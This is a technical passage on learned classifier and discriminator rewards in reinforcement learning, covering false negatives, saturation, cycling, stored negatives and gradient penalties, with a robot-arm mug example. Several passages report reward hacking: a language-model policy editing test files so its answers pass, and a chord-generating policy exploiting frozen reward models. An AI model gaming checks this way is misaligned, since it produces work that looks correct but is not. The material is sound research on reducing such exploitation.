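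The corrected loss also helped in the offline experiments by Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, where a policy learned from a fixed collection of recordings. On a block-sliding task, the average total reward was 173 with an ordinary classifier, 214 with the corrected loss and 312 with the true reward. Giving 1 to demonstrated states and 0 to all others, as a classifier that had memorised its examples would, produced only 58. On stacking, the corrected loss raised the result from 232 to 257.

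### Choosing η while the policy improves

Xu and Denil say that η should increase as the policy improves, but in these experiments they kept it fixed and tuned it, choosing 0.25 for GAIL on the walker, 0.5 on lifting and 0.7 on stacking. This is the reverse of the order one would expect if η measured the share of successes, because the policy came close to the expert most easily on the walker and least easily on stacking. In the offline recordings, only about a quarter of the attempts had succeeded, yet η was 0.5 on every task. In practice, η seems to partly control how strongly the classifier may reject the policy's states.

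Tuning also requires a way to measure how well each policy performs. On lifting, Xu and Denil compared policies trained with different values and found that 0.5 was best. The discriminator rejected nearly everything at lower values and accepted nearly everything at higher ones. They could rank the policies because the simulator provided the true reward. A user with 80 photographs would have to run the robot several times and judge the results by eye.

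A fixed η can also lose its effect as the policy improves. If η is 0.5 and the policy matches the success examples exactly, the corrected loss gives a score of 0.5 everywhere, just as ordinary balanced training does. Old failures in the replay buffer only delay this.

Xu and Denil suggest a schedule for η or a running estimate, but they test neither. The simplest way to keep a running estimate is to have a person periodically check a random sample of the buffer. The person would estimate the share of stored states that show success, which can differ greatly from the share of attempts that succeed. The arm that reaches the coaster at step 30 of 50 succeeds in every attempt, but only 40% of its states are successes. The highest-scoring images that the Berkeley robot showed to a person can't provide the estimate, because successes are far more common among them than in the buffer as a whole.

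If 20 of 50 random images show success, the estimate of η is 0.4, with a 95% interval from about 0.28 to 0.54. In the example, any η above 0.41 makes the weight at the goal negative, so a value near the bottom of the interval is safer. An η of 0.3 gives 0.74 at the goal and 0.01 elsewhere. This leaves some false negatives, but they are less harmful than false positives.

A designer who has collected near-misses by hand could use them too. Xu and Denil derive a loss that combines successes, confirmed failures and unlabelled states, but they do not test it.

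### Accepting only confirmed successes

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHIL*, take a different approach for robots that practise under a person's supervision. They don't estimate the share of successes, but keep adding positives that the operator has confirmed. Their system, released in August, builds on the HIL-SERL method and retrains the classifier as follows:

1. The operator confirms when the robot has completed the task. Those images become positives, and all the others become provisional negatives.
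2. The classifier trains with five negatives for each positive. A penalty keeps its outputs close to those of the original classifier.
3. The software tests the new classifier on a quarter of the labelled images, which it has kept out of training. It rejects the update unless the average of the accuracies on positives and negatives is above 92%.
4. If the classifier passes, the weights of the one in use move a tenth of the way towards the new weights.

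The classifier's own predictions never become positive labels. If the classifier wrongly accepts an image and ends the attempt, that image still enters training as a negative, so the mistake can't reinforce itself. The robot receives a reward from the classifier only if the score exceeds 0.95 for two images in a row.

Zhang and colleagues tested the classifier on two tasks, changing the scene twice during training. They measured how often it agreed with the operator's confirmations, again averaging the accuracies on positives and negatives. When the robot had to push a piece of candy, agreement started near 95%, dropped after each change and recovered to about 96% by the end. The original classifier, left frozen, fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. When the robot had to stow a medicine box, agreement dropped to about 65% after one change and ended at about 91%, compared with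 about 40% for the frozen classifier.

The policies improved as well. Under changed lighting, the complete system succeeded in 93% of attempts at pushing and 73% at stowing, compared with 70% and 47% without the classifier updates. These rates are based on 60 attempts for the complete system and 30 for the version without updates. They come from one selected policy per condition, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

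The agreement figures probably make the updated classifier look better than it is. They come from random samples of all the images collected so far, including some that the updated classifier had trained on, while the frozen classifier had trained on none of them. Zhang and colleagues state that they measured agreement with confirmations, not true success. If the operator misses a success, the image counts as a failure in both training and the test. A classifier that correctly accepts the image gets a lower accuracy score, and the held-out test can't reveal the labelling mistake because it uses the same labels.

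If the operator missed the same fraction of successes everywhere, the scores of all successes would fall equally and keep their order. But suppose the operator confirms 80% of successes in bright light and 40% in dim light. The classifier would then give a state in dim light that is always a success the same score as a state in bright light that is a success only half the time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards don't remove this bias.

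The system can also produce more false negatives as its classifier improves. When the classifier detects a success before the operator reacts, it ends the attempt, and the system adds the image to the training data as a failure because nobody confirmed it. If the classifier is usually faster than the operator, many of the robot's successes would be labelled as failures. The operator could prevent this by confirming or rejecting each attempt after it ends. Someone who can't see the classifier's scores could also label a separate random sample of images afterwards, to measure how many real successes the classifier still rejects.

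## When the classifier separates the two sets too easily

Mislabelled successes only matter once the policy succeeds fairly often. Early in training, none of the policy's states look like success, so the classifier can label nearly every image correctly after very little training. If it becomes confident enough, it scores all the policy's states close to zero, and the reward no longer distinguishes better attempts from worse ones. This is called *saturation*.

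Suppose the mug starts 30 cm from the coaster and the arm has pushed it at most 5 cm. After a little training, the classifier might score an untouched mug at 0.05 and one pushed 5 cm at 0.10. With log D as the reward, the push raises the reward by 0.69, which is a useful signal. With more training on the same images, both scores might fall to 0.000001, and the push no longer raises the reward. The second classifier has a lower training loss because both images really are failures, so training for longer can reduce the loss while making the classifier useless as a reward.

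### Why a perfect classifier gives no direction

Goodfellow and colleagues recommended training the generator to maximize log D in the early rounds, when the discriminator rejects everything the generator makes. They also advised against training the discriminator to completion in every round, because it would overfit a finite set of examples. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) showed in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that the discriminator can keep rejecting everything even when the generator improves.

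A colour image of 48 by 48 pixels has 6,912 numbers, but the images from one robot vary in far fewer ways, because seven joint angles and the position of the mug determine almost everything in the picture. The policy's images therefore form a thin surface in the space of all possible images, and the user's photographs form another. Two such surfaces can cross, but they almost never coincide, just as two crossing sheets of paper share only a line. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that some classifier then separates the two sets with 100% accuracy, and that the classifier's slope is zero on both sets, so a tiny change to any image in either set leaves that image's score the same.

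An image generator learns from that slope, so it stops learning when the slope is zero. A policy learns only from the scores, because training makes actions that lead to above-average scores more likely. If every state the policy can reach has the same score c, no action leads to an above-average score. In the *policy gradient*, a common training method, the change to the weights is the average of c·∇log π(a|s) over the policy's actions. Since π·∇log π equals ∇π, this average is c times the gradient of the sum of all the action probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero and the average change to the weights is zero too.

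When the classifier saturates and scores failures near zero, using log D as the reward gives the policy large differences in reward that are mostly accidental, while D itself or −log(1 − D) gives it almost none. Scores of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ tell the policy nothing useful, but their logarithms differ by 6.9, as much as those of 0.001 and 1. Lowering a failure's score from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ reduces the classifier's loss by only about a millionth, so training does almost nothing to put such scores in a sensible order.

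The theorem says that such a classifier exists, not that training will find it.

### Pausing the policy to test the discriminator

In *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) checked how quickly a classifier learns to separate the two sets. They used *adversarial motion priors* (AMP), a method that trains a simulated humanoid to move like a person in motion-capture recordings. AMP's classifier, called the discriminator, receives pairs of successive body positions, with the recordings as positives and the policy's movements as negatives.

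In one test, a walking policy was trained for 0.5, 2 or 5 million steps and then no longer updated. The discriminator was retrained to tell 74 recordings from this fixed policy's movements, and it reached 100% accuracy within 75 iterations. Its slope and its scores for the policy's movements both fell to nearly zero, as Arjovsky and Bottou's argument predicts.

In another test, Diwan and colleagues stopped training the policy after 2, 5 or 10 million steps but continued to train the existing discriminator. They then recorded the rewards from several independent runs of the unchanged policy. The rewards varied widely, and their range differed greatly between the three stages, though the variation shrank the longer the policy had trained. They plot this variation but don't quantify it. Some of it may come from the policy, which can move differently between runs even with the same weights. Scoring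 one stored set of movements repeatedly would have isolated the discriminator's share.

They attribute the variation to the discriminator, which gives arbitrary scores to movements it hasn't trained on. The policy produces some of these movements after each update. In a further test that supports this account, they distorted the recorded movements by increasing amounts. The average score fell, as it should, but the scores at any given level of distortion varied widely relative to their average.

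Even so, AMP learned to walk. Diwan and colleagues compared it with NEAR, the alternative they propose, over five training runs per task. AMP's average error in body position matched NEAR's on walking, was slightly higher on running, and was lower on the other four tasks. They say why adversarial methods work this well is an open question, and suggest that the changing inputs to the discriminator may help. In ordinary training, the discriminator doesn't get 75 iterations against a fixed policy, so the paused tests show what happens when it gets far ahead of the policy. They also cover only the first sixth of the 60 million steps in the main walking experiments.

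NEAR avoids the race by not retraining. It learns a reward from the recordings before the policy starts, after adding noise to them at 50 strengths. The strongest noise spreads the recordings so widely that even an untrained policy's movements fall among them and get a meaningful score. As the policy improves, the algorithm switches to weaker noise. The reward is never trained on the policy's states as negatives, so nothing corrects it if the policy finds a false positive. NEAR also did worse than AMP with little data, with position errors of 0.66 and 0.78 on the two tasks with a single recording, compared with 0.41 and 0.58 for AMP.

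### Separation by irrelevant features

The two sets can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose the user photographs the mug in the afternoon and the robot practises at night. Every success example is then brighter than every policy negative, so brightness alone separates them. A network can learn brightness quickly because it only has to average the pixels, while learning the position of the mug relative to the coaster takes much longer. Once the classifier separates the sets by brightness, further training changes it little. The correction from each success example is proportional to 1 − D, so at a score of 0.99 it is a fiftieth of what it was at 0.5, and the classifier may never learn where the mug is.

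The arm can't change the lighting, so it gets a low score whatever it does. Adding more policy negatives doesn't help, because the robot collected all of them at night. Bumping the camera by a centimetre has the same effect, since it shifts the background in every image. *Combating False Negatives* dealt with wrong labels, but here the reward can fail even when every label is right. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) addresses this weakness in adversarial imitation from camera images by restricting the discriminator so that its reward depends on task-relevant features.

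Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect in language models that learned to solve maths and science problems from worked solutions, with a discriminator's score as the reward. If all the expert's solutions are positives and all the policy's are negatives, the discriminator can separate them by writing style alone. To put both styles under both labels, the researchers counted a policy's solution as a positive if its final answer matched the expert's, and they made extra negatives by inserting errors into expert solutions, such as changing a plus to a minus.

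On a set of school maths problems, a small model trained with labels based only on who wrote the solution got 31% of the answers right. Matching the final answers raised this to 56% and raised the correlation between the reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. Adding the altered expert solutions raised the policy's success rate only slightly, from 56% to 58%, but the reward's correlation with correctness rose to 0.54 and its correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

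Style may not account for the whole improvement. The original labels marked the policy's correct solutions as negatives, so matching the answers removed these false negatives too. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

In the mug example, the equivalent of an altered expert solution is a photograph of a failure from the same session as the successes. If the user also photographs the mug beside the coaster in afternoon light, brightness separates the classes less well. Confirmed successes from the robot's practice also help, because they add positives taken at night. Randomly changing the brightness of training images, similar to the recolouring that Xu and Denil used, makes brightness less reliable too. All of these steps take little effort compared with a failed training run. They should come before any adjustment of the training schedule, because a classifier that relies on brightness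 gives no information about the mug, even if it learns more slowly.

### Slowing the classifier down

If the two sets differ for legitimate reasons, the designer can limit how far the classifier gets ahead of the policy. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, for a program that plays chords to a live melody without knowing the next notes. Frozen reward models scored how well the chords fitted the melody, and the policy exploited them by repeating a few simple chords that fitted but were dull.

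They added a retrained discriminator, with chord sequences from real songs as positives and the policy's sequences as negatives. Its reward, −log(1 − D), counted as much as the score for fitting the melody. The schedule had two phases:

1. For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator trained once after every five.
2. From then on, it trained only if its average reward to the policy over the last three updates was above 1.0. Otherwise it stayed frozen.

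A reward of 1.0 corresponds to a score of 0.63. A discriminator that can't separate the two sets gives a score of 0.5, which is a reward of only 0.69, so the policy has to do better than that before the discriminator trains again. Over 1,000 policy updates, the discriminator trained 67 times, 40 times in the first phase and 27 in the second, where it trained about once every 30 policy updates. Wu and colleagues also used *label smoothing*, which replaces the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets, so that complete confidence raises the loss instead of lowering it.

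The discriminator largely restored the variety. Averaged over three training runs, a measure of the number of distinct chord patterns was 20.9 without it, 25.5 with it, and 27.9 for the real songs. The share of melody notes that belonged to the chord being played rose slightly, from 47.7% to 49.7%. With a different reinforcement learning algorithm, variety rose from 16.9 to 26.6, so the benefit isn't specific to one algorithm.

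Wu and colleagues also changed parts of the reward. Doubling the weight of the discriminator's reward lowered the share of matching notes to 45.6% and didn't increase variety. Giving the discriminator the melody as well as the chords reduced variety to 23.5, perhaps because it could memorise particular pairs from the training songs. They didn't vary the update schedule, so the results support the combination but not the specific ratio of one to five or the threshold of 1.0.

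One of these experiments suggests a drawback of slow updates. The reward included fixed penalties for breaking musical rules, such as producing an invalid sequence. When Wu and colleagues removed the penalties, the policy started producing invalid sequences, even though the discriminator was still in place and real songs contain none. They don't report how the discriminator scored these sequences. It may have given them low scores that the other rewards outweighed, or it may have trained too rarely to learn the difference.

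The threshold could cause the second of these. If a frozen discriminator scores a bad sequence at 0.6, the reward is 0.92, and the discriminator stays frozen no matter how often the policy repeats the sequence. The average can also hide a serious false positive. If a fifth of attempts get 3.0 by exploiting an error and the others get 0.2, the average is 0.76, so the discriminator doesn't train and the error stays. A threshold on the highest-scoring tenth of attempts would catch this case sooner.

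### Training the classifier more often

Fanconi and colleagues chose the opposite ratio, with three discriminator updates for every policy update, and trained the discriminator for 250 steps before the policy started to learn. They argue that with only one update per policy update, the discriminator lags behind the policy, which makes the reward noisy and easy to exploit. To keep the target steadier, they drew the training data from the 50 most recent batches.

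Fanconi and colleagues' policies beat ordinary training on the expert's solutions in seven of nine combinations of model and task, counting the best of three reward types for each combination. On the school maths problems, one model with seven billion parameters answered 85.8% correctly, compared with 70.1% after ordinary training. The same model reached only 38.4% when the discriminator scored every word fragment of the solution instead of only the end. Updating the discriminator three times per policy update therefore doesn't guarantee a stable reward. Fanconi and colleagues don't report results for other ratios.

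Differences between the two studies explain much of the contradiction. In the music study, the labels depend only on where a sequence came from, so the discriminator can easily improve too quickly for the policy to keep up. In the reasoning study, the policy's solutions appear under both labels, and some of the negatives are expert solutions with a single error. This task is harder and takes more training, and high accuracy is more likely to mean that the discriminator has learned something about reasoning.

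An outdated discriminator also has different consequences in the two studies. The chord policy can still learn from the frozen reward models while the discriminator stays unchanged for 30 updates. In the reasoning study, the discriminator provides the whole reward, so the policy can exploit any error until the next discriminator update. A robot trained with VICE has labels like the music study's and a reward like the reasoning study's, so it faces both risks.

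The update ratios are also less different than they look. Wu and colleagues set the discriminator's peak learning rate to 180 times the policy's in their music study, while Fanconi and colleagues set it to twice the policy's in their reasoning study. Multiplying these learning-rate ratios by the number of discriminator updates per policy update gives 36 for the first phase of the music study and 6 for the reasoning study. By this crude measure, the discriminator that trained less often moved further for each policy update. The networks are too different for an exact comparison, but copying an update ratio without the learning rates makes little sense.

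The chord policy had already learned to predict chords from real songs, and the language models could already solve many of the problems. The states an untrained robot arm visits overlap much less with its success examples, so saturation is the more immediate danger. It is reasonable to start with few classifier updates and add more if the policy keeps returning to states that a person would reject.

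### Warm-up, clipping and gradient penalties

A *warm-up* trains the classifier before the policy uses its rewards. Without one, the first rewards come from a network with random weights and can push the policy in any direction. But the policy doesn't change while the classifier warms up, and Diwan and colleagues produced saturation in 75 iterations by training a classifier against an unchanging policy. The 250 steps in the reasoning study were probably safe because the labels didn't depend on where the text came from. For an arm that moves at random, a much shorter warm-up is better, ending once the classifier ranks a few test images correctly.

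*Reward clipping* replaces any reward beyond a fixed limit with the limit itself. It prevents a few extreme scores from dominating an update, a real risk with log D and with the log-odds, log D − log(1 − D). But it can also make the reward flatter and remove the signal for partial progress. With log-odds clipped at −5, scores of 0.0001 and 0.001 both give a reward of −5 instead of −9.2 and −6.9.

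Fanconi and colleagues tested several clipping ranges on the school maths problems with another small model. The success rate was 57% with limits of ±1, 54% with ±3, 58% with ±5, 52% with ±10 and 58% with no clipping. The differences follow no pattern, and they consider clipping a secondary choice. Their training algorithm also rescales the rewards within each group of solutions, which already limits the effect of extreme values. An algorithm that uses raw rewards may benefit more from clipping.

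A *gradient penalty* adds a term to the classifier's loss, such as λ‖∇D(x)‖², that grows with the steepness of the classifier's output at the training images. A classifier that jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 over a tiny change in the image then has a higher loss than one that rises gradually. Suppose the log-odds must rise from −5 to 5 as the mug approaches its goal from 30 cm away. If the rise happens within the last millimetre, the arm gets no signal until the mug is nearly there. If the rise is spread evenly, each centimetre adds about 0.33 to the log-odds.

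The same smoothness makes it harder to reject near-misses. At a slope of 0.33 per centimetre, a mug that overhangs the coaster by 5 mm scores only about 0.17 lower than one in the right place. The penalty also requires extra computation, and λ has to be tuned. Diwan and colleagues list a gradient penalty with a weight of 5 among their settings for AMP, but they don't compare runs with and without it. The loss they give for the paused tests doesn't include the penalty, so those tests may exaggerate how quickly AMP saturates in normal use.

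### Signs of saturation

Classifier accuracy near 100% is the easiest sign to monitor, but early in training it can be harmless. An untrained arm almost never succeeds, so a good classifier should label nearly all its images correctly. High accuracy is more worrying if it continues after the arm starts to succeed, or if the classifier can separate images that ought to look alike. To test for the second problem, the user can photograph the starting scene, with the mug far from the coaster, when taking the success examples. These photographs should score about the same as the first images of the robot's attempts. If they score much higher, the classifier is using the lighting, the camera position or something else unrelated to the task.

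Flat rewards across a batch are more direct evidence. The designer should measure their spread before any rescaling, because an algorithm that divides by the spread can put rewards of 0.0010 and 0.0011 as far apart as 0.1 and 0.9. Rewards can also be flat because the arm did the same thing in every attempt. To check for this, the designer can score a few reference images with the mug 30, 20, 10 and 0 cm from the coaster. If the rewards rise in that order, the classifier still rewards progress toward the coaster, and the policy needs to explore more.

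To check whether rewards are changing while the behaviour stays the same, the designer can store one batch of images and score it again after each round of retraining. If all the scores shift by the same amount, the change is harmless as long as attempts have a fixed length. If the images' ranking by score changes from round to round, the policy is learning from noise, and the classifier needs fewer updates, a lower learning rate or a stronger gradient penalty.

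Accuracy near 50% can mean that the policy matches the examples, or that the classifier has failed to learn the task. In some of Fanconi and colleagues' runs, the discriminator's accuracy fell or the reward rose without any lasting improvement in the share of correct answers. They therefore treat a drop in the discriminator's accuracy as progress only if the policy also does better on problems outside the training set.

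## When policy and classifier go round in circles

Slowing the classifier down can keep its reward informative, but it doesn't stop the classifier from forgetting. If the negatives in each round come only from the latest policy, a false positive disappears from the training data soon after the policy stops visiting it. Its score can then rise again and the policy can return to it, which is called *cycling*.

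### A worked example

Suppose the user takes 100 photographs as success examples. In 98, the mug is on the coaster, which is the goal state G. In one, the mug hangs over the edge (F1), and in another it stands behind the coaster, at an angle that makes it look correctly placed (F2). The user overlooks both mistakes, so the success examples put probability 0.98 on G and 0.01 on each false positive. In every round, the policy spends half its time at the start state, which no photograph shows, and half at the state it is aiming for.

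The best score for a state is still pE/(pE + pπ), calculated from its shares of the success examples and the negatives. With fresh negatives only, the scores after each round are these:

| Policy's target | Score at G | Score at F1 | Score at F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.98/0.98 = 1 | 0.01/(0.01 + 0.5) = 0.02 | 0.01/0.01 = 1 |
| F2 | 0.98/0.98 = 1 | 0.01/0.01 = 1 | 0.01/(0.01 + 0.5) = 0.02 |
| G | 0.98/(0.98 + 0.5) = 0.66 | 0.01/0.01 = 1 | 0.01/0.01 = 1 |

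A state that is missing from the negatives scores 1 even if only one photograph in a hundred shows it. When F1 drops to 0.02, the policy therefore moves to F2 or G, whichever is easier to reach. If it moves to F2, the score at F1 returns to 1. If it reaches G, the score there drops to 0.66 while both false positives score 1. The policy has then learned the task but gets a higher reward for failing at it, so the cycle continues.

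The policy and classifier would be in balance if the policy divided its time away from the start in the same proportions as the photographs. It would then spend 0.49 of its total time at G and 0.005 at each false positive. All three states would score 0.67, so the policy would gain nothing by shifting time among them. But a policy that always moves to the highest-scoring state overshoots this balance in every round.

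Now suppose that half the negatives in the last round come from the earlier visits to F1 and F2. These stored negatives are 50% start, 25% F1 and 25% F2, while the fresh ones are 50% start and 50% G. In the mixture, G has a share of 0.25 and each false positive a share of 0.125, so

D(G) = 0.98/(0.98 + 0.25) = 0.80

D(F1) = D(F2) = 0.01/(0.01 + 0.125) = 0.07

With log D as the reward, the policy gets −0.23 at G and −2.60 at either false positive, so it stays at G.

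This arithmetic assumes that the classifier can set each state's score separately and fits the data exactly in every round. A real network starts each round with its previous weights and changes them only a little, so the score at F1 would rise gradually over several rounds instead of jumping to 1. If no photograph shows a false positive, the loss neither raises its score nor holds it down after the policy leaves. Real cycles should therefore be slower and less regular than this one. The original VICE is more prone to them than the robot version because it discards every batch after use.

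### The smallest model of the oscillation

Policy and classifier can also go round in circles without any false positives. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, showed this with a GAN that has only two parameters, θ for the generator and ψ for the discriminator. The real data always equal 0, the generator always outputs θ, and the discriminator outputs ψx for an input x.

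In terms of the mug, θ could be its distance to the right of the coaster's centre, with every photograph showing it exactly at the centre. The discriminator can only learn whether positions further right or further left look more like the policy's work. In this model a high output marks generated data, the reverse of D, so the generator moves towards lower outputs. If both parameters change at the same time, with learning rate h, the updates are

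θ_new = θ − h·f′(θψ)·ψ

ψ_new = ψ + h·f′(θψ)·θ

Here f(t) = −log(1 + exp(−t)), which is the usual logarithmic loss with its sign reversed. Its slope, f′, is 0.5 at t = 0.

Suppose the mug starts to the right of the centre, so θ is positive. The discriminator's slope ψ rises, which pushes the mug to the left. The slope keeps rising until the mug reaches the centre, so it is steepest when the mug should stop. The mug overshoots, and the slope starts to fall. By the time the slope reaches zero, the mug is far out on the left, and the same thing happens in the other direction.

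The only balance point is θ = ψ = 0, where the mug is centred and the discriminator has no preference. To find out whether training approaches it, square the two updates and add them. The cross terms cancel, which leaves

θ_new² + ψ_new² = (1 + h²·f′(θψ)²)·(θ² + ψ²)

The factor is greater than 1 for every learning rate, so each step ends further from the balance point than it started. Each step is at right angles to the line from the balance point, so it follows the tangent of a circle around that point and ends outside the circle. With h = 0.2, a full circle near the balance point takes about 63 steps and ends about 37% further out than it began.

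With infinitely small steps, training would follow the circle exactly. When Mescheder and colleagues updated the two parameters in turn, training also went round in stable cycles. In their analysis, no fixed number of discriminator steps per generator step makes the cycles shrink near the balance point. They also tried a faster learning rate for the discriminator, which didn't help. The update schedules that limit saturation therefore don't stop this kind of cycling.

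A gradient penalty does work in this model. It adds (γ/2)·ψ² to the discriminator's loss, which pulls the slope towards zero:

ψ_new = ψ + h·(f′(θψ)·θ − γψ)

With any positive γ and a small enough learning rate, training that starts near the balance point converges to it. At γ = 1, the two parameters settle without circling. For a full network, the penalty is (γ/2) times the average of ‖∇D(x)‖² over the real data. In the same two-parameter model, training does not converge with a related penalty that holds the slope near a fixed nonzero size.

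For larger GANs, Mescheder and colleagues prove convergence only if training starts near an equilibrium and the generator can reproduce the data exactly. A robot's policy can't exactly match photographs that show only finished tasks. The proof also assumes that the generator follows the discriminator's gradient, whereas the policy learns from scores. The penalty is sensible to try with VICE, but convergence isn't guaranteed.

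### Half the negatives from earlier rounds

The best test of stored negatives comes from language models. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, released by Meta AI in September, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) trained small models (the students) to imitate a larger one (the teacher), a process called *distillation*. The teacher, GPT-5 Chat, supplied written answers but not the probabilities it assigned to them. A discriminator therefore learned to score the teacher's answers above the student's for the same prompt, and the student used those scores as its reward.

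The existing method, GAD, takes all its negatives from the current student. Ma and colleagues replaced half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from a pool of the 4,096 most recent, which covered about 16 training steps. Each stored comparison included the prompt, the teacher's answer and the student's answer. They kept the batch size and the number of discriminator updates the same, so the gain couldn't come from extra training. The student still learned only from fresh answers.

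Ma and colleagues trained two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, three times with each method. The students answered four sets of prompts, and three other language models graded the answers against reference answers on a scale where 50 means equally good. Averaged over the four sets, the stored negatives raised the score by between 1.0 percentage points (from 48.1 to 49.1) and 2.0 (from 43.1 to 45.1), depending on the student and the judge. Scores were higher with the stored negatives in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, though Ma and colleagues point out that these are not independent tests, since they share prompts and references.

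They also measured how often the discriminator preferred the teacher's answer to a fresh answer from the student, just before each of 748 updates. Guessing would give 50%. With fresh negatives only, accuracy dropped below 50% six times, reaching a low of 41.4%. With stored negatives, it dropped below 50% once, to 46.1%. During such a dip, the discriminator prefers the student's answers more often than the teacher's, as one would expect if the student had just found a weakness in the discriminator.

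The dips come from a single training run per method, so the difference between six dips and one could easily be luck. Ma and colleagues also didn't check whether the student was returning to mistakes it had made before. Their results show that stored negatives help a little and suggest that they make training steadier. This is not direct evidence that cycling occurred or that the stored negatives stopped it.

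### Why memory changes the reward

Ma and colleagues explain the benefit with the density ratio. For a given prompt, the discriminator's best score for an answer y is

r(y) = log(τ(y)/q(y)) + constant

where τ(y) is the probability that the teacher gives that answer, and q(y) is its probability among the negatives. If a share ρ of the negatives comes from the pool, then q = (1 − ρ)·π + ρ·h, where π is the current student's distribution and h the pool's. Stored negatives therefore change the reward itself, even for a discriminator that fits its data perfectly.

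In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the current student does the opposite. If all the negatives come from the current student, A scores log 16 = 2.77 higher than B. If half are instead stored from earlier students that gave each answer equally often, the negatives contain 35% A and 65% B, and the gap falls to log 7.43 = 2.01. A still scores higher, but the reward responds less to the latest change in the student.

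Storing old comparisons also limits forgetting. The discriminator's total loss is at least ρ times its loss on the stored comparisons, so the total can't be low if it gets the old cases badly wrong. Suppose the student stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer. The fresh negatives then contain only refusals, and training on them alone does nothing to keep the discriminator's score for invented facts low. If half the negatives are stored ones that include invented facts, scoring those facts highly still raises the loss.

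However, the stored negatives also pull the reward away from the one that exactly fits the current student. Ma and colleagues treat this as a *bias* and weigh it against the *variance*, which measures how much the learned reward varies from one training run to another. They assume that a discriminator trained on fresh negatives is right on average. The pool then gives a smaller mean squared error if

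V_pool + B² < V_fresh

where V_pool and V_fresh are the two variances and B is the bias. In the example, the bias in the gap between A and B is 2.01 − 2.77 = −0.77 before rounding, and its square is 0.59. For that gap alone, the pool has to reduce the variance by more than 0.59 to be worthwhile. Ma and colleagues don't measure the bias or the variance, so the condition says when stored negatives would help without showing that it held in their experiments.

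The condition also uses the fresh-negative reward as the ideal, which is the wrong standard if the aim is to remove false positives. In the mug example, the exact fresh-negative reward is higher at F1 and F2 than at G once the policy succeeds. The stored negatives correct this by moving the reward away from the fresh-negative reward. Ma and colleagues' measure counts all of that correction as bias, although the correction is why the policy stays at the goal.

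### Short and long memories

A pool of recent negatives delays cycling but does not prevent it if the policy stays away from a false positive for longer than the pool keeps each negative. In the mug example, once all the stored negatives come from rounds at G, the scores at F1 and F2 return to 1.

Damani, Puri and colleagues use a longer memory in *Right in the Right Way* (July 2026). They train language models on tasks with an automatic check, such as fixing a program so that it passes its tests. The reward is the discriminator's score if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's passing answers from demonstrations, which people wrote for most of the tasks. To reduce cycling and forgetting, half of its negatives come from a buffer of the most recent passing answers. The other half come from a *reservoir*, an approximately uniform random sample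 of all the passing answers so far. New answers replace random old ones, so the reservoir covers the whole run without growing.

The difference is easy to calculate for the mug. Suppose the store samples evenly from n earlier rounds, of which one was at F1, one at F2 and the rest at G. If half the negatives are stored, each false positive has a share of 0.25/n. The scores then change as follows:

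| Earlier rounds in the store | Score at G | Score at F1 and F2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The false positives' scores take 50 rounds to catch up with the goal's. If the policy then visits one of these states for a round, that visit enters the store and lowers the state's score again. A uniform memory therefore makes such visits about as rare as the mistakes in the photographs, but doesn't end them. With a pool of fixed length, the scores at F1 and F2 would jump back to 1 as soon as the pool no longer contained any old visits.

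In one of Damani and colleagues' tasks, the policy could pass the check either by solving an arithmetic puzzle or by altering the test file. The discriminator couldn't entirely rule out answers that altered the file, because a tenth of the demonstrations did so too. Policies trained on the check alone altered the test file in more than 96% of answers. With the discriminator, this behaviour became more common around step 30, then quickly fell to nearly zero. Damani and colleagues think the discriminator learned to recognise it once it was common.

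That rise and fall is the first half of a cycle, and they don't report a second rise. A good memory should prevent one, but their comparisons don't show whether the buffers did, because they vary the discriminator's input features and how the two rewards are combined, not the buffers. They also say that engineering effort reduced the instability of adversarial training but didn't eliminate it.

### The cost of remembering

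The first drawback is that the classifier responds more slowly to new mistakes. Suppose the policy finds a third false positive, F3, which also has a share of 0.01 in the photographs, and spends half its time there. F3's score drops in one round to 0.02 if all the negatives are fresh, and to 0.04 if half are stored. But if the classifier draws its negatives evenly from a large buffer in which 5% of the steps are new, F3 has a share of 0.025 in the negatives and still scores 0.29. Both language-model studies reserve half of each batch for recent negatives, which limits this delay.

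The delay can also make oscillations worse. In the two-parameter GAN, suppose half of the discriminator's negatives show the mug's present position and half a fading average of its past positions. When the mug crosses the centre from the right, the average is still on the right, so the discriminator keeps steepening the slope that pushes the mug left, and the overshoot grows. Near the balance point, the solution spirals outward for a memory of any length, even with infinitely small steps, whereas fresh negatives alone would give a steady circle. With a penalty of γ = 1, the same system converges.

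Stored negatives therefore help when the policy jumps between separate false positives, because they keep the abandoned ones in the training data, but they don't help when the policy drifts back and forth around the right answer. A designer who sees both problems can combine stored negatives with a gradient penalty, since each method addresses only one of them.

The second drawback is that old negatives may include real successes. In the robot version of VICE by Singh and colleagues, these stay in the replay buffer labeled as failures. While the policy is improving, early failures outnumber them, so the harm comes later. Suppose the arm has succeeded for a long time and then starts to fail because someone has moved the camera. If all the negatives were fresh, they would contain no successes, and the score at G would return to 1. If half still come from the successful period, the score at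 G is only 0.80, which gives the policy a weaker signal to recover.

Damani and colleagues don't have this problem in the same form, because all their negatives have passed the check and the discriminator only classifies them by whether they resemble the demonstrations. The check itself protects correct answers from incorrect ones. VICE has no such check, so its memory should be more selective.

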